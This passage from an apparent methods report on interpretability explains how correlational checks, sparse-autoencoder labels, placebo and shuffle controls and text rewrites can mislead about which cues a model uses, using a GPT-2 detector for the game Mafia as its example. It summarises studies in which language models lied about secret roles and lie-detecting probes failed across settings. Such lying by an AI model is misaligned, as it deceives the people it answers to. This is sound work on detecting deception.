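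That only helps with features that somebody has counted. If mafiosi and talkative bystanders both tend to write in lower case when they accuse someone, and the model bases its scores on lower case, accusations will correlate with the scores however large the sample is, and analysing accusation counts alone would not show why.

Broad features are especially likely to hide narrower ones. Hartwig and Bond found that the strongest correlates of suspicion were overall impressions, such as seeming incompetent (.59) or ambivalent (.49). They suggest that such impressions consist of many smaller behaviours, but knew of no study that had tried to identify those behaviours. In the Mafia study, "expressing confusion" could likewise combine question marks, short replies and phrases like "no idea".

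### Partial correlation and regression

If researchers have measured a possible confounder *Z*, they can ask how strongly the feature and the score correlate once *Z* is held fixed. The partial correlation is

$$r_{FS \cdot Z} = \frac{r_{FS} - r_{FZ}\,r_{SZ}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{FZ}^2)(1-r_{SZ}^2)}}$$

The numerator subtracts the correlation that *Z* alone would produce under the product rule. The denominator rescales the result, because holding *Z* fixed leaves less variation in both the feature and the score. In the spelling example, the numerator is 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0, so no correlation remains after allowing for the role.

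For the eight speakers in the labelled Mafia game, holding the role fixed shrinks the correlation between *D* and the predictions from −0.52 to −0.33. The second figure combines a strong negative correlation among the bystanders with the opposite pattern in the two mafiosi. Features 1 and 3 overlap, and each one's correlation with the predictions also falls when the other is held fixed, from +0.46 to +0.13 for Feature 1 and from +0.52 to +0.30 for Feature 3. With so few players, these figures illustrate the method rather than establish anything about GPT-2.

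Sometimes a confounder explains the scores completely, which leaves the partial correlation undefined. In the invented game with Ana, Ben and the others, message counts account for the whole score, so the top and bottom of the fraction are both zero. The undefined result is a strong hint that accusations are not needed to explain the scores.

Multiple regression holds several properties fixed at once. A researcher might fit

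$$S = \beta_0 + \beta_1 F + \beta_2 N + \beta_3 T + \varepsilon$$

where *N* is the number of messages. The weight β₁ is then the difference in score that goes with one more accusation, among players who have the same role and sent equally many messages.

*The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) discusses a similar case. A judge estimates people's intelligence from each person's high school rating and their father's IQ. The judge ignores the father's IQ, but the two items are highly correlated. If the high school rating correlates at 0.8 with the judgments and at 0.7 with the father's IQ, then the father's IQ will correlate with the judgments at 0.56. Hoffman shows that a regression on both items correctly gives the father's IQ a weight of zero.

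The regression gets this right because it includes the item that the judge used. The researcher knows every item that the judge could have seen on a printed sheet, but a chat transcript has no such list. A regression on accusations, messages and role will still mislead if the model bases its predictions on the use of lower case.

Errors in measuring a confounder can also leave a spurious correlation after researchers control for it. Suppose that a confounder correlates at 0.7 with both the feature and the score and accounts for their entire correlation of 0.49. If the researchers measure it perfectly, the partial correlation is zero. If they hand-code it with a reliability of 0.6, the partial correlation is 0.28, which will be highly significant in a large enough sample. Message counts are convenient controls because software can count them without error, but a control such as "friendliness"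 would have this problem.

A regression that assumes a straight line between messages and scores would also miss some of the effect of talking, and could attribute it to accusations. When each message adds 0.3 to the log-odds, three extra messages raise a new player's score from 0.24 to 0.44, but raise the score of someone who has already sent ten only from 0.86 to 0.94. Using log-odds instead of probabilities in the regression solves this for GPT-2.

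*What Is the Right Null Model for Linear Regression?* (2009) criticizes the "easy slide from regression to causation" in social science, where researchers treat any variable with a significant weight as an influence. Researchers can make the same mistake when interpreting a model. If the regression includes the likely alternatives, a nonzero β₁ is better evidence than a plain correlation that the model uses the feature. But that evidence depends on the researchers' own list of alternatives.

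### When a feature in use shows no correlation

The absence of a correlation can mislead too, as with the earlier model in which accusations and questions cancelled each other out.

Hoffman's paper includes a less artificial pattern, taken from a statistics textbook. In the Mafia version, accusations correlate with the score at 0.40 and with message counts at 0.707, but message counts do not correlate with the score. A regression then gives accusations a weight of +0.80 and message counts a weight of −0.57.

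A model could easily behave like this. It might respond to accusations but adjust for how many messages a player sends, scoring ten accusations in ten messages as more suspicious than ten in fifty. Message counts would then matter a great deal, but the two effects of talking more would cancel out, because talkative players make more accusations, which raises their scores, and the adjustment lowers them again.

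Hoffman was worried about the opposite mistake. The regression would produce the same −0.57 if the judge had never seen the second item, because the weights depend only on the three correlations. He therefore proposed a "relative weight" for each item,

$$w_i = \frac{\beta_i\, r_i}{R^2}$$

where $r_i$ is the item's own correlation with the judgments and *R*² is the share of their variance that the whole regression accounts for. In this example, accusations get a relative weight of 1 and messages get 0. This protects a researcher from crediting the judge with an item that the judge never saw. But it also gives 0 to message counts in the model that makes an allowance for them. The three correlations fit both cases, so no formula based on them can tell which one is true.

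A feature can also have opposite effects in different situations. If a model treats an accusation on the first day as suspicious and one on the last day as reassuring, the average effect may be close to zero. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, warn that the importance of a single cue may be impossible to assess if a judge does not simply add up the cues.

### What psychologists learned from studying human judges

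Psychologists faced these problems long before language models existed, because they could not observe a judge's thinking directly either. Their main tool was Brunswik's lens model, which describes a judge who must use visible cues to infer something they cannot see. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the basic idea came from Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider, and Brunswik developed it to study visual perception.

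Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, applied Brunswik's approach to clinical judgment. In his 1955 example, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four aspects of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. A typical psychologist's estimates correlated with the patients' tested IQs at 0.47. Hammond also correlated each cue with the estimates, with the tested IQs and with the other cues. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, call this work the precursor of much "policy capturing" research, which infers a judge's rules from a series of past judgments. A correlation check on a model applies the same method to the model's predictions.

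The lens model comes with an equation that splits a judge's accuracy into three parts. For people trying to detect lies, Hartwig and Bond arrived at

$$0.21 = 0.36 \times 0.63 \times 0.93$$

The 0.21 on the left is the correlation between lying and being judged a liar. On the right, 0.36 is how well a regression on observable cues predicts who is lying, and 0.63 is how well such a regression predicts whom the judges suspect. The 0.93 is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. Hartwig and Bond conclude that people are bad at detecting lies mainly because liars behave so much like honest people, and that relying on the wrong cues plays little part.

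The 0.93 was calculated from the other three numbers, not measured directly, on the assumption that the errors of the two regressions are unrelated. If the errors are related as closely as is typical in other fields, the value drops to between 0.73 and 0.86, which would still be high.

Much of Hartwig and Bond's evidence is also correlational, but the truth is only a minor confounder. The amount of detail in a statement correlates with lying at −.20, and judgments of lying correlate with actual lying at .21. By the product rule, the shared link to the truth would produce a correlation of only −.04 between detail and suspicion, whereas the actual figure is −.37. The truth explains little of this correlation because human judges are so inaccurate, but it could explain a lot of it for an accurate AI detector.

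Studies of human judges also have trouble separating one cue from the others. Hartwig and Bond note that their coefficients describe one cue at a time, because the published studies do not report the regressions needed to separate all 66.

### Models that predict a judge without describing the judge

Hoffman asked what researchers have learned once their formula predicts a judge's decisions almost perfectly. He compared such a formula to a chemical one. Calcite and aragonite are both CaCO₃, but their crystals have different structures, and mineralogists call one a paramorph of the other. The chemical formula is correct and useful, but it can't be used to tell the two minerals apart. Hoffman called a formula that reproduces someone's judgments a "paramorphic representation" because it similarly may not show how the person made them.

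He illustrated the point with two formulas for combining positive cues *X* and *Y*:

$$J = X + Y \qquad \text{and} \qquad J = \sqrt{X^2 + Y^2 + 2XY}$$

The two procedures always give the same answer, although one involves a single addition and the other involves squares, a product and a root. Someone who sees only the judgments cannot tell which procedure the judge followed.

One psychologist in Hoffman's data described his method for judging how sociable people were from eight personality scores. He said he looked for overall patterns, paid attention mainly to extreme scores and considered some scores in pairs. Hoffman reports a formula built to match this description, with products for the pairs and extra weight for extreme scores. Its predictions correlated with the psychologist's judgments at 0.88. An ordinary weighted sum of the eight scores did slightly better, at 0.91.

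Hoffman argued that a weighted sum can closely imitate many procedures that are not weighted sums, so we cannot firmly conclude that the psychologist was just adding up scores. He did remark, however, that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are. In the Mafia study, *D* is also a weighted sum, so even perfect agreement between *D* and GPT-2 would not reveal GPT-2's procedure.

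Weighted sums of cues generally predict human judgments well. Karelaia and Hogarth analysed about five decades of lens model studies in *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007). Hartwig and Bond quote a 2008 paper by the same researchers, in which simple regressions on the cues predicted human judgments with an average correlation of .81.

### What correlational evidence is good for

Hoffman did not see this as a defect, because he thought a mathematical model of judgment only had to predict the judgments and suggest further tests, not resemble anything inside the judge. Researchers who only want to predict a model's output can take the same position. If accusation counts predict which players a detector will flag, a person reading the chat can use them to anticipate the flags, whether the detector responds to accusations or to something correlated with them.

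The check is also quick, since one person can label a Mafia game in under half an hour. It requires only the texts and the scores, so outsiders can run it on a company's past decisions even if the company no longer uses the model or will not let them query it. It works with real texts written by people, in which behaviours occur together as they normally do.

In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) gave five language models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, old loan applications from a German bank and asked for a credit decision on each. They then fitted a regression to each model's decisions, using the 20 facts listed in every application. Given one applicant the model had approved and one it had rejected, the regression ranked the approved one higher 91% to 94% of the time. For the bank's own decisions, the figure was 78%.

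All five models agreed with the bank on 44% to 54% of a balanced set of cases, but in the regressions, the weights they appeared to give to the facts varied much more. On average, the models seemed to put less weight than the bank had on sex, marital status and whether the applicant was a foreign worker. This is useful for an auditor to know, and Weller and Barkett found it using only the models' decisions.

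Weller and Barkett's setting avoids some of the difficulties of Mafia. Each applicant was described only by the 20 facts, so no other fact about the applicant could be the real reason for a decision, and nobody had to label anything by hand. But the facts are correlated, and Weller and Barkett used ridge regression, which keeps weights small and tends to share them among correlated facts. A fact that a model ignored could therefore receive some of the weight that should go to another. They describe the weights as a proxy for the decision process, which seems right.

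Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, points out that researchers can examine a language model's internal states directly, whereas they can only infer which cues a human judge uses. But those states can contain information that does not affect the model's answers. Laubrock trained simple classifiers on the internal states of six open models and their post-trained versions. For statements containing a negation, the classifiers could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model, yet several of the models without post-training did not use this information when they answered. Finding accusations represented inside a detector would therefore not prove that the detector uses them.

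Asking the model about a feature has a similar weakness. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) tested language models on 500 scenarios and measured separately whether a model could identify a cue when asked and how much the cue changed its judgment. The two results often did not match, so even if a model can list every accusation in a transcript, the accusations may have little effect on its judgment.

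Prediction from correlated features works only as long as the features stay correlated. Suppose a detector's scores depend on how many messages a player sends, but an auditor's formula predicts them from how many accusations the player makes. The formula will do well in ordinary games, where talkative players accuse more. Now suppose players hear that accusing looks suspicious and switch to small talk, sending as many messages as before. The formula will predict low scores for the talkative players, but the detector will still flag them.

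## False attributions and the controls that expose them

An auditor makes a false attribution if they say a detector's scores depend on accusations when the detector only counts messages. There are several kinds of false attribution, and a control that exposes one kind may miss another.

| Error | Example from Mafia |
|---|---|
| Naming a feature the model does not use | The model responds to spelling, and accusations follow its scores only because mafiosi accuse more |
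| Naming a stand-in | The model responds to players' names, and researchers report that it responds to accusations, which usually contain a name |
| Missing a feature the model uses | Accusations raise scores and questions lower them, but the same players do both, so neither shows a correlation |
| Explaining one case with a general pattern | Accusing raises scores on average, and researchers give it as the reason for a score that came from something else |

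### The bystander who scored 0.98

In the labelled Mafia game, the bystander P0 got the highest score of any player. Ibraheem and colleagues explain that P0 resembled the mafia by "regularly referencing and accusing other players". This describes P0 accurately, since P0's counts are the most mafia-like of any bystander's, but it explains the score less well. In this table, "other mentions" are references to players for purposes other than elimination.

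| Player | Accusations | Other mentions | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 2 | 2 | 0.98 |
| P1 | 2 | 0 | 0.93 |
| P2 | 5 | 0 | 0.78 |
| P3 | 2 | 0 | 0.63 |
| P4 | 1 | 3 | 0.47 |
| P5 | 2 | 1 | 0.43 |

P2 made accusations more than twice as often as P0 and scored 0.20 lower. P4 referred to other players as often as P0 and scored 0.47, although P4's two expressions of confusion might have lowered that score. P5 is the closest match to P0, with counts that differ by only one mention that was not an accusation, but their scores are 0.55 apart.

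Across the eight players who spoke in this game, the predictions have a correlation of 0.52 with accusations and 0.01 with other mentions. P0 made more of these other mentions than P1, P3 or P5, but no more accusations.

A straight line fitted to *D* and the predictions of the other seven speakers gives P0 a score of 0.65. Those seven average 0.58, so the counts account for only 0.07 of the 0.40 by which P0 exceeds that average.

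The accusations may still have mattered, because GPT-2 processes the wording and P0's two accusations could have sounded much more like a mafioso's than P5's did. The likelihood ratios of P0's messages would help test this. If GPT-2 started from log-odds of −1.15, as assumed earlier, P0's messages must have added about 5.0 to reach a score of 0.98. The explanation would look plausible if the two accusations contributed 4.0 of that, but not if most of it came from a greeting. Ibraheem and colleagues do not report these ratios.

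### Written reasons for suspecting the wrong player

Kao and colleagues built a GPT-4-Turbo detector that writes out its reasons, and they print two examples from games between copies of GPT-4o. Stevie and River were the mafiosi in both. The detector named River each time but missed Stevie, naming the bystander Ronny in one example and the bystander Elliot in the other. It wrote that Ronny deflected suspicion onto others and questioned the motives behind votes, and that Elliot kept pointing at possible mafiosi and accused and voted against River.

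A detector's stated reason can be true even when its answer is wrong. For example, a detector that raises the score of anyone who deflects suspicion will sometimes flag an innocent player under attack. The detector might also have identified River correctly from something it never mentioned, so a right answer does not confirm the stated reason.

The detector's reasons are more worrying than its wrong answers. It counted Elliot's vote against River as a sign of guilt even though it had named River as Elliot's partner. Kao and colleagues call this reasoning tenuous, because mafiosi rarely vote against each other. In the other example, the detector described River's vote against Ronny as "strategic distancing" between partners. If voting against a partner and supporting one both count as suspicious, almost any player could be accused on these grounds.

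Kao and colleagues print the names above the reasons. A language model produces text from beginning to end, so if it wrote the names first, the reasons cannot have influenced them, though they may still describe cues that did. But the printed order may not be the original one, because Kao and colleagues say they prompted for step-by-step reasoning, which normally comes before the answer.

A simple control would be to tell the detector that it had named two other players, such as Noah and Brook, and ask it to explain why. If the new reasons were just as fluent and detailed, fluency and detail would not be evidence that an explanation is correct. Researchers would have to rewrite Ronny's messages to find out whether deflecting suspicion affects the prediction.

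### Labels on a model's internal activity

Some researchers look for explanations inside the model instead. When a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, and a single number usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that learns to rebuild each list from a few patterns in a large dictionary:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j$$

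Here *x* is the layer's activity, $d_j$ is a pattern and $z_j$ is the strength of that pattern, which is zero for nearly all of them. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

so the network pays both for errors in the rebuilt list and for the patterns it activates. Researchers call the patterns latents, or features. ("Latent" avoids confusion with behavioural features.) The dictionaries that Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained for the small model Gemma-2-2B have 73,728 latents each. Nobody can label so many by hand, so researchers usually have a language model read the passages that activate a latent most and write a short description.

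*The Secret Agenda* tested such labels in a hidden-role game. The researchers gave each model a written history of five rounds, told it that it was the secret leader of one side, and had the other players demand to know its allegiance. All 38 models lied at least once. In Gemma 2, one latent labelled as secrecy in interactions activated reliably during the lies, but most latents with labels about deception did not.

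The researchers then adjusted more than 100 latents in Llama 3.3 70B, including one labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". Whether they turned that latent fully up or fully down, the model still claimed to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs. Turning down a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas. This positive control shows that the adjustment method works for at least some topics, so the failure with lying was not simply due to a broken tool.

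One explanation is that the labels were wrong. A latent that activates on stories about betrayal could get the label "deception and betrayal", but "I am a Snail" contains no such story. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) similarly distinguishes the contexts in which a latent is active from its effect on the output.

The model's activity may still contain information about lying when the relevant latents are inactive. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that a dictionary can split one concept across several latents, or let a specialised latent take over part of a broader concept.

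Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained simple classifiers to recognise lies from a model's internal activity. They report the probability that a classifier rates a random lie as more deceptive than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is chance. One classifier scored 0.84 on lies in which a model tried to convince the user of something false about itself, but only 0.13 on lies in which a model denied knowing something hazardous. On the second kind, it usually rated the honest answers as more deceptive, so it had presumably learned a proxy for lying that accompanies lies in one setting and honest answers in the other.

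Classifiers using activity recorded after a follow-up question scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when trained and tested on the same kind of lie. Replacing the raw activity with sparse-autoencoder latents made little difference. Lies can thus be easy to separate from honest answers within one setting even if no latent can accurately be labelled "deception".

The failed adjustments are ambiguous too, because a model can have a spare route to the same output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two components both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Removing either component changes nothing because the other still works, so a researcher who removes one at a time will miss both. In *The Secret Agenda*, suppressing three latents at once occasionally did prevent lying, but it also made the text much less coherent. Either a spare route or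 general damage to the model could explain that result.

A label may reveal little about a latent's effect. In another exception, the researchers turned a latent labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" fully up, and the model produced guilt-ridden admissions that resembled public apologies.

*The Secret Agenda* describes its findings as preliminary. The researchers had no budget for computing, lost some records when a hosting service closed, and ran between 2 and 30 trials per model, which they say is too few for statistical significance in most cases. Their prompt also told the models to play "ruthlessly to win". The study shows that many labels in the dictionaries it examined were poor indicators of lying in this game, which is a good reason to test labels before relying on them.

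### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows how a bad test can favour the wrong label. Suppose a unit in a network responds to pets. Given pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, it activates for the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Active pictures that fit the label | Fitting pictures that activate the unit | Overlap |
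|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a unit activates for every picture of a pet and for no others. A researcher cannot tell "pet" from "animal" by looking only at pictures that activate the unit, or "pet" from "dog" by looking only at pictures that fit the label. The overlap is the number of pictures that both activate the unit and fit the label, divided by the number that do at least one. Of the three labels, only "pet" gets a perfect score.

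Looking only at the highest-scoring players in Mafia has the same weakness as looking only at active pictures. The top three all accused someone, but they also all named someone and sent messages, so the broadest description fits as well as the narrowest.

Oikarinen and colleagues propose two checks on any measure of fit. One deletes half of the correct labels at random and the other adds incorrect labels, and a sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of the 18 measures they tried passed, but Pearson's correlation was one of them, which supports using the correlation check. If we deleted half of the accusation marks in the labelled Mafia game at random, the correlation with the predictions would typically fall from 0.52 to about 0.37. The score falls as it should, but eight players are far too few to distinguish the two values.

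A label can also fit other latents as well as it fits its own. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalyses the largest public collection of labels written by human experts and finds that 82.1% of the latents have a label that also covers other latents. Testing whether a label predicts one latent's activity can't reveal this, so the paper proposes scoring each label by how well it distinguishes its latent from the others.

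Lamsiyah and colleagues rank the evidence for a label similarly. A few selected examples are weak evidence, and correct predictions on new examples are stronger. The strongest evidence includes "hard negatives", which are examples that resemble the feature but lack its defining property. For accusations, "Hi Mandy" is a hard negative because it names a player without accusing anyone.

### Where interpretations go wrong

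The revised version of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts failed interpretations into four groups by cause. The Mafia check has examples of each.

- **Estimation error.** The result depends on which data the researchers happened to use, or they did not correct for multiple tests. Here, all the players come from one game.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly. P1 and P3, with their identical counts and different scores, are an example.
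- **Non-identifiability.** Incompatible explanations fit equally well, as when talking and accusing both follow the scores.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim.** Researchers measure one thing and make a claim about another, for example by reporting a correlation as evidence of use.

More data and better statistics reduce estimation error. To address much of the mismatch problem, the paper recommends comparisons with systems known to lack the supposed mechanism. Non-identifiability is harder to fix, because repeating the same measurement cannot distinguish two explanations that make the same prediction for every observation.

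### Placebo features

A placebo feature is one that the model cannot be using. Researchers count it the same way as the real feature and measure how strongly it correlates with the scores.

The Mafia records allow a good control because they include the time of every message, which is not part of the text that GPT-2 scores. A researcher could count the messages that each player sent in the first 15 seconds of any minute. About a quarter of all messages should fall in that window, roughly the share that named another player. Talkative players will have higher counts, so under the earlier assumptions about talkativeness, this meaningless feature would correlate with the scores at about 0.45. A correlation of 0.46 for references to other players would then be little evidence that the scores track those references.

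A single placebo could correlate unusually strongly or weakly with the scores by chance, so it is better to create a thousand by randomly reassigning each game's accusation marks among that game's messages. If accusing matters beyond how much a player talks, the real marks should correlate with the scores more strongly than nearly all the random ones.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* compares targeted adjustments inside a model with random ones. Suppressing three latents together made the model insert odd placeholder codes, such as capital letters in brackets, in roughly one text in ten. Any strong disturbance might have done the same, so the experiment also pushed the model's activity in 50 random directions. Only 6 of the resulting 2,400 texts contained apparent codes. *The Secret Agenda* reports no such random adjustments, which makes it hard to interpret the few targeted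 adjustments that did affect lying.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies a more formal kind of placebo, the "knockoff", to latents. A knockoff is an artificial copy that has the original's correlations with the other latents but no connection of its own to the outcome. An irrelevant latent is equally likely to score higher or lower than its copy. If 50 latents score higher than their copies by a wide margin, and 5 copies score higher than their originals by the same margin, about 5 of the 50 apparent discoveries are probably false.

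### Shuffled predictions

Another control shuffles the scores among the players and leaves the feature counts unchanged. Repeating this many times shows how often chance produces a correlation as strong as the observed one.

Accusations and scores correlate at 0.80 for the five invented players from the start. We can list all 120 ways of assigning the scores to the players, and 8 of them give a correlation of at least 0.80. The one-sided *p*-value is therefore 8/120, or 0.067.

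A shuffling test can expose different false attributions depending on what the researchers hold fixed. In the earlier example, the model used only spelling, but the player's role produced a correlation of 0.30 between accusations and scores. If we shuffle the scores among all players, the shuffled correlations will centre on 0, and in a large sample 0.30 will look highly significant. If we shuffle only among players with the same role, mafiosi keep their generally higher scores, and the shuffled correlations will centre on 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The real correlation then looks no different from the shuffled ones, which is the correct result because the model did not use accusations.

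Also keeping the shuffles within each game prevents differences between games from creating a correlation. The labelled game allows 1,440 such shuffles, because the mafiosi can be ordered in 2 ways and, for each of those, the six bystanders who spoke can be ordered in 720.

If researchers selected a feature because it fitted the data, they must repeat the selection each time they shuffle the labels. *The Secret Agenda* takes 149 prompts about insider trading and compares those where the model made the trade with those where it refused. From about 65,000 latents, it selects the ones that differ most between the two groups and plots their activity. The plots separate the groups clearly, but with so many latents to choose from, even randomly assigned groups would appear to differ on the selected ones. Repeating the selection with shuffled labels would show how much of the separation comes from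 the selection itself.

The researchers also made plots without selecting latents. These show separate groups too, which is better evidence. Even so, the top latents had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns". The researchers see signs of ethical decision-making in such patterns, but the latents could be responding only to the wording of trading documents.

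### A detector that sees only message counts

Ibraheem and colleagues compared their models with random guessing, which does not depend on how much a player says. A detector that uses only the number of messages would be a tougher comparison. Among the players who spoke, mafiosi sent 9.2 messages on average and bystanders 5.3, so ranking players by message count should beat random guessing. If it did about as well as GPT-2, there would be little reason to look for subtle cues in the language. Anyone can test this on the published transcripts without training a model.

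The same detector can also test the correlation check, because it cannot be using accusations or names. Under the earlier assumptions, references to other players would correlate with message counts at about 0.76, so the check would produce a stronger result for this detector than the 0.46 for GPT-2 in the labelled game.

To test whether accusations help predict GPT-2's scores once message counts are known, researchers can fit one formula that uses only message counts and another that uses both, then compare the formulas' errors on held-out games.

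### The same analysis on an untrained network

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if an analysis finds the same "explanation" in it as in a trained one, training did not produce what the analysis found. Besides the correlations described earlier, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a simple classifier trained on a random BERT's activity predicted better than chance whether a film review was positive. This result is not a fluke, because random layers scramble the words but don't destroy them, so a classifier can still pick up traces of words like "terrible".

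The paper therefore proposes replacing random guessing with random networks as the baseline. Researchers run the whole analysis on the real network and on *B* randomised ones, and calculate

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised networks that do at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

If 7 of 100 randomised networks match the real one, *p* is 8/101, or 0.08. With only 20 networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, just under 0.05.

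The choice of baseline made a large difference in the paper's experiments, each of which used 100 randomised networks. Classifiers trained on any layer of the real BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomised versions. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The last layers of the real Pythia-160m predicted the latitude and longitude of places clearly better than randomised layers did, although much of the information was already present in the representations of individual words.

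Labels for latents have the same problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary language models and on versions with random weights. In many settings, automatically written labels scored about equally well for both. But latents from random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers. Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. Autoencoders with partly fixed random components scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

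A GPT-2 with entirely random weights would be an awkward baseline for the Mafia check. The score adds up evidence over a player's messages, so if the random weights happen to make most messages slightly more likely for a mafioso, talkative players will get high scores. Other random weights will give them low scores. Accusations could then correlate strongly with the scores in either direction, so researchers would have to compare the absolute values of the correlations.

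A closer comparison is a GPT-2 trained on the same games with the roles shuffled among the players in each game. This network learns how people chat in Mafia, but the shuffling leaves no reliable connection between language and role for it to learn. If accusations correlate as strongly with its scores as with the real model's, that correlation is not evidence of what the real model learned about mafiosi.

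### Controls for the Mafia check

A new check could use about 18 games, with scores from models that did not train on them. Before seeing any scores, the researchers would name accusations as the feature to test and choose one measure, such as the partial correlation between accusations and the score's log-odds, with message count and role held fixed. They could then run these comparisons:

| Control | Result that would support accusing | What the opposite result would suggest |
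|---|---|---|
| Count mentions of a name without an accusation | They follow the scores much less closely than accusations do | The model may respond to names |
| Reassign the accusation marks at random 1,000 times | Fewer than 50 sets of marks match the real ones | The amount of talk, or chance, may be enough |
| Shuffle scores within each game and role 1,000 times | Fewer than 50 shuffles match the real correlation | Role, game or chance may be enough |
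| Predict the scores from message counts alone | Adding accusations improves predictions in new games | Accusations may add nothing to message counts |
| Train 100 models on shuffled roles | Fewer than five match the real model | The pattern may not depend on what the model learned about roles |

Only the first of these needs additional hand-coding, and the coders can do it while they mark accusations.

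All five controls guard against overstating how much the model relies on accusations. To guard against missing a feature that the model uses, the researchers can plant one. They could take the message-count detector's scores, add a fixed amount to the log-odds for every accusation, and run the check on the adjusted scores. If the check misses the planted effect, then finding no effect in GPT-2 is little evidence that GPT-2 ignores accusations. By varying the amount, they can learn how large an effect must be for the check to detect it with 18 games.

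Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of sparse autoencoder on artificial data built from 3,200 known patterns. In the more realistic version of the data, all four reproduced about 71% of the variation, which would have looked like success if the patterns had not been known. But three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the patterns.

An explanation of a single player's score, such as P0's, needs its own evidence even if accusing passes every comparison in the table. The researchers should look at the likelihood ratios of that player's messages and find another player with similar counts but a different score.

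Accusations could also pass all five comparisons because of a stand-in that nobody has thought to count, such as the lower-case typing in the earlier example.

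## Changing the behaviour and watching the prediction

Suppose players usually type their accusations in lower case, and a model responds to the lower case. A researcher can test whether the accusations affect the scores by replacing them with harmless remarks, also in lower case, and running the model again. If the scores hardly change, the accusations were not responsible for them. The test works even if the researcher hasn't thought of lower case, as long as the edits preserve it.

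### Average effects and average differences

Imagine two versions of every text *t*, identical except that $t(1)$ has the feature and $t(0)$ lacks it. If *S* is the model's score, the average effect of the feature over *n* texts is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[S(t_i(1)) - S(t_i(0))\big]$$

Only one version of each text exists, so someone has to write the other. The tempting shortcut is to compare different texts, taking the average score of the $n_1$ texts that have the feature and subtracting the average score of the $n_0$ texts that lack it:

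$$\text{naive difference} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,\text{has it}} S(t_i) - \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,\text{lacks it}} S(t_i)$$

For a yes-or-no feature, the naive difference is the correlation check in different units. Among the five invented players from the start of the report, the four who accused someone score 0.35 on average and Ana, who accused nobody, scores 0.10, so the naive difference is 0.25. But that model only counts messages, so the effect of accusing someone on its prediction is 0.

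The naive difference always splits into two parts:

$$\text{naive difference} = \text{effect where the feature is present} + \text{gap that would exist without it}$$

For the five players, the first part is 0 and the second is 0.25. Differences in talkativeness and a shared link to the players' roles both contribute to the second part, and collecting more texts does not shrink it.

Removing a feature from texts that have it can also have a different effect from adding it to texts that lack it. A model's score for a player might rise with the first accusation and not change with later ones. Adding one accusation to the text of a player who made none would then raise the score, while removing one of P2's five would not change it. Removing the feature helps explain why a detector flagged certain players, and adding it helps show what would get other players flagged.

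In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which score a chatbot's responses so that developers can train the chatbot to get higher scores. GPT-4o proposed behaviours that might explain why a reward model scored one response above another. The researchers then added each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Depending on the reward model, adding the behaviour had the expected effect for 46–50% of the proposals and removing it for 44–47%, but only 35–38% passed both tests. Some of the failures may be due to poor edits. Even so, a researcher with four plausible features, as in the Mafia study, should not be surprised if two or three fail.

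### Why one rewrite is not enough

A person can edit a six-word Mafia message in under a minute, but researchers usually use a language model to edit thousands of longer texts. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o to change only one attribute of a text, such as its sentiment. GPT-4o usually changed the attribute, but it also tidied the text, nearly always correcting typos.

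To show the damage this can do, they chose an attribute that should not matter to a reward model, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They put typos only into the reviews that did. GPT-4o rewrote each review to reverse the attribute, then rewrote the result to restore it. Here are the reward model's scores for two of the reviews:

| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
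|---|---|---|---|
| "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr…" | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| "My girlfriend once brought around The Zombie Chronicles…" | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

The first review starts with a vowel in the original and again after the second rewrite. The second review does so only after the first rewrite, which begins "An ex-girlfriend". Subtracting the score without a vowel from the score with one gives three different estimates of the effect:

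| Comparison | First review | Second review | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two originals (naive) | | | −2.4 |
| Original and rewrite | −2.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Rewrite and rewrite of the rewrite | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.05 |

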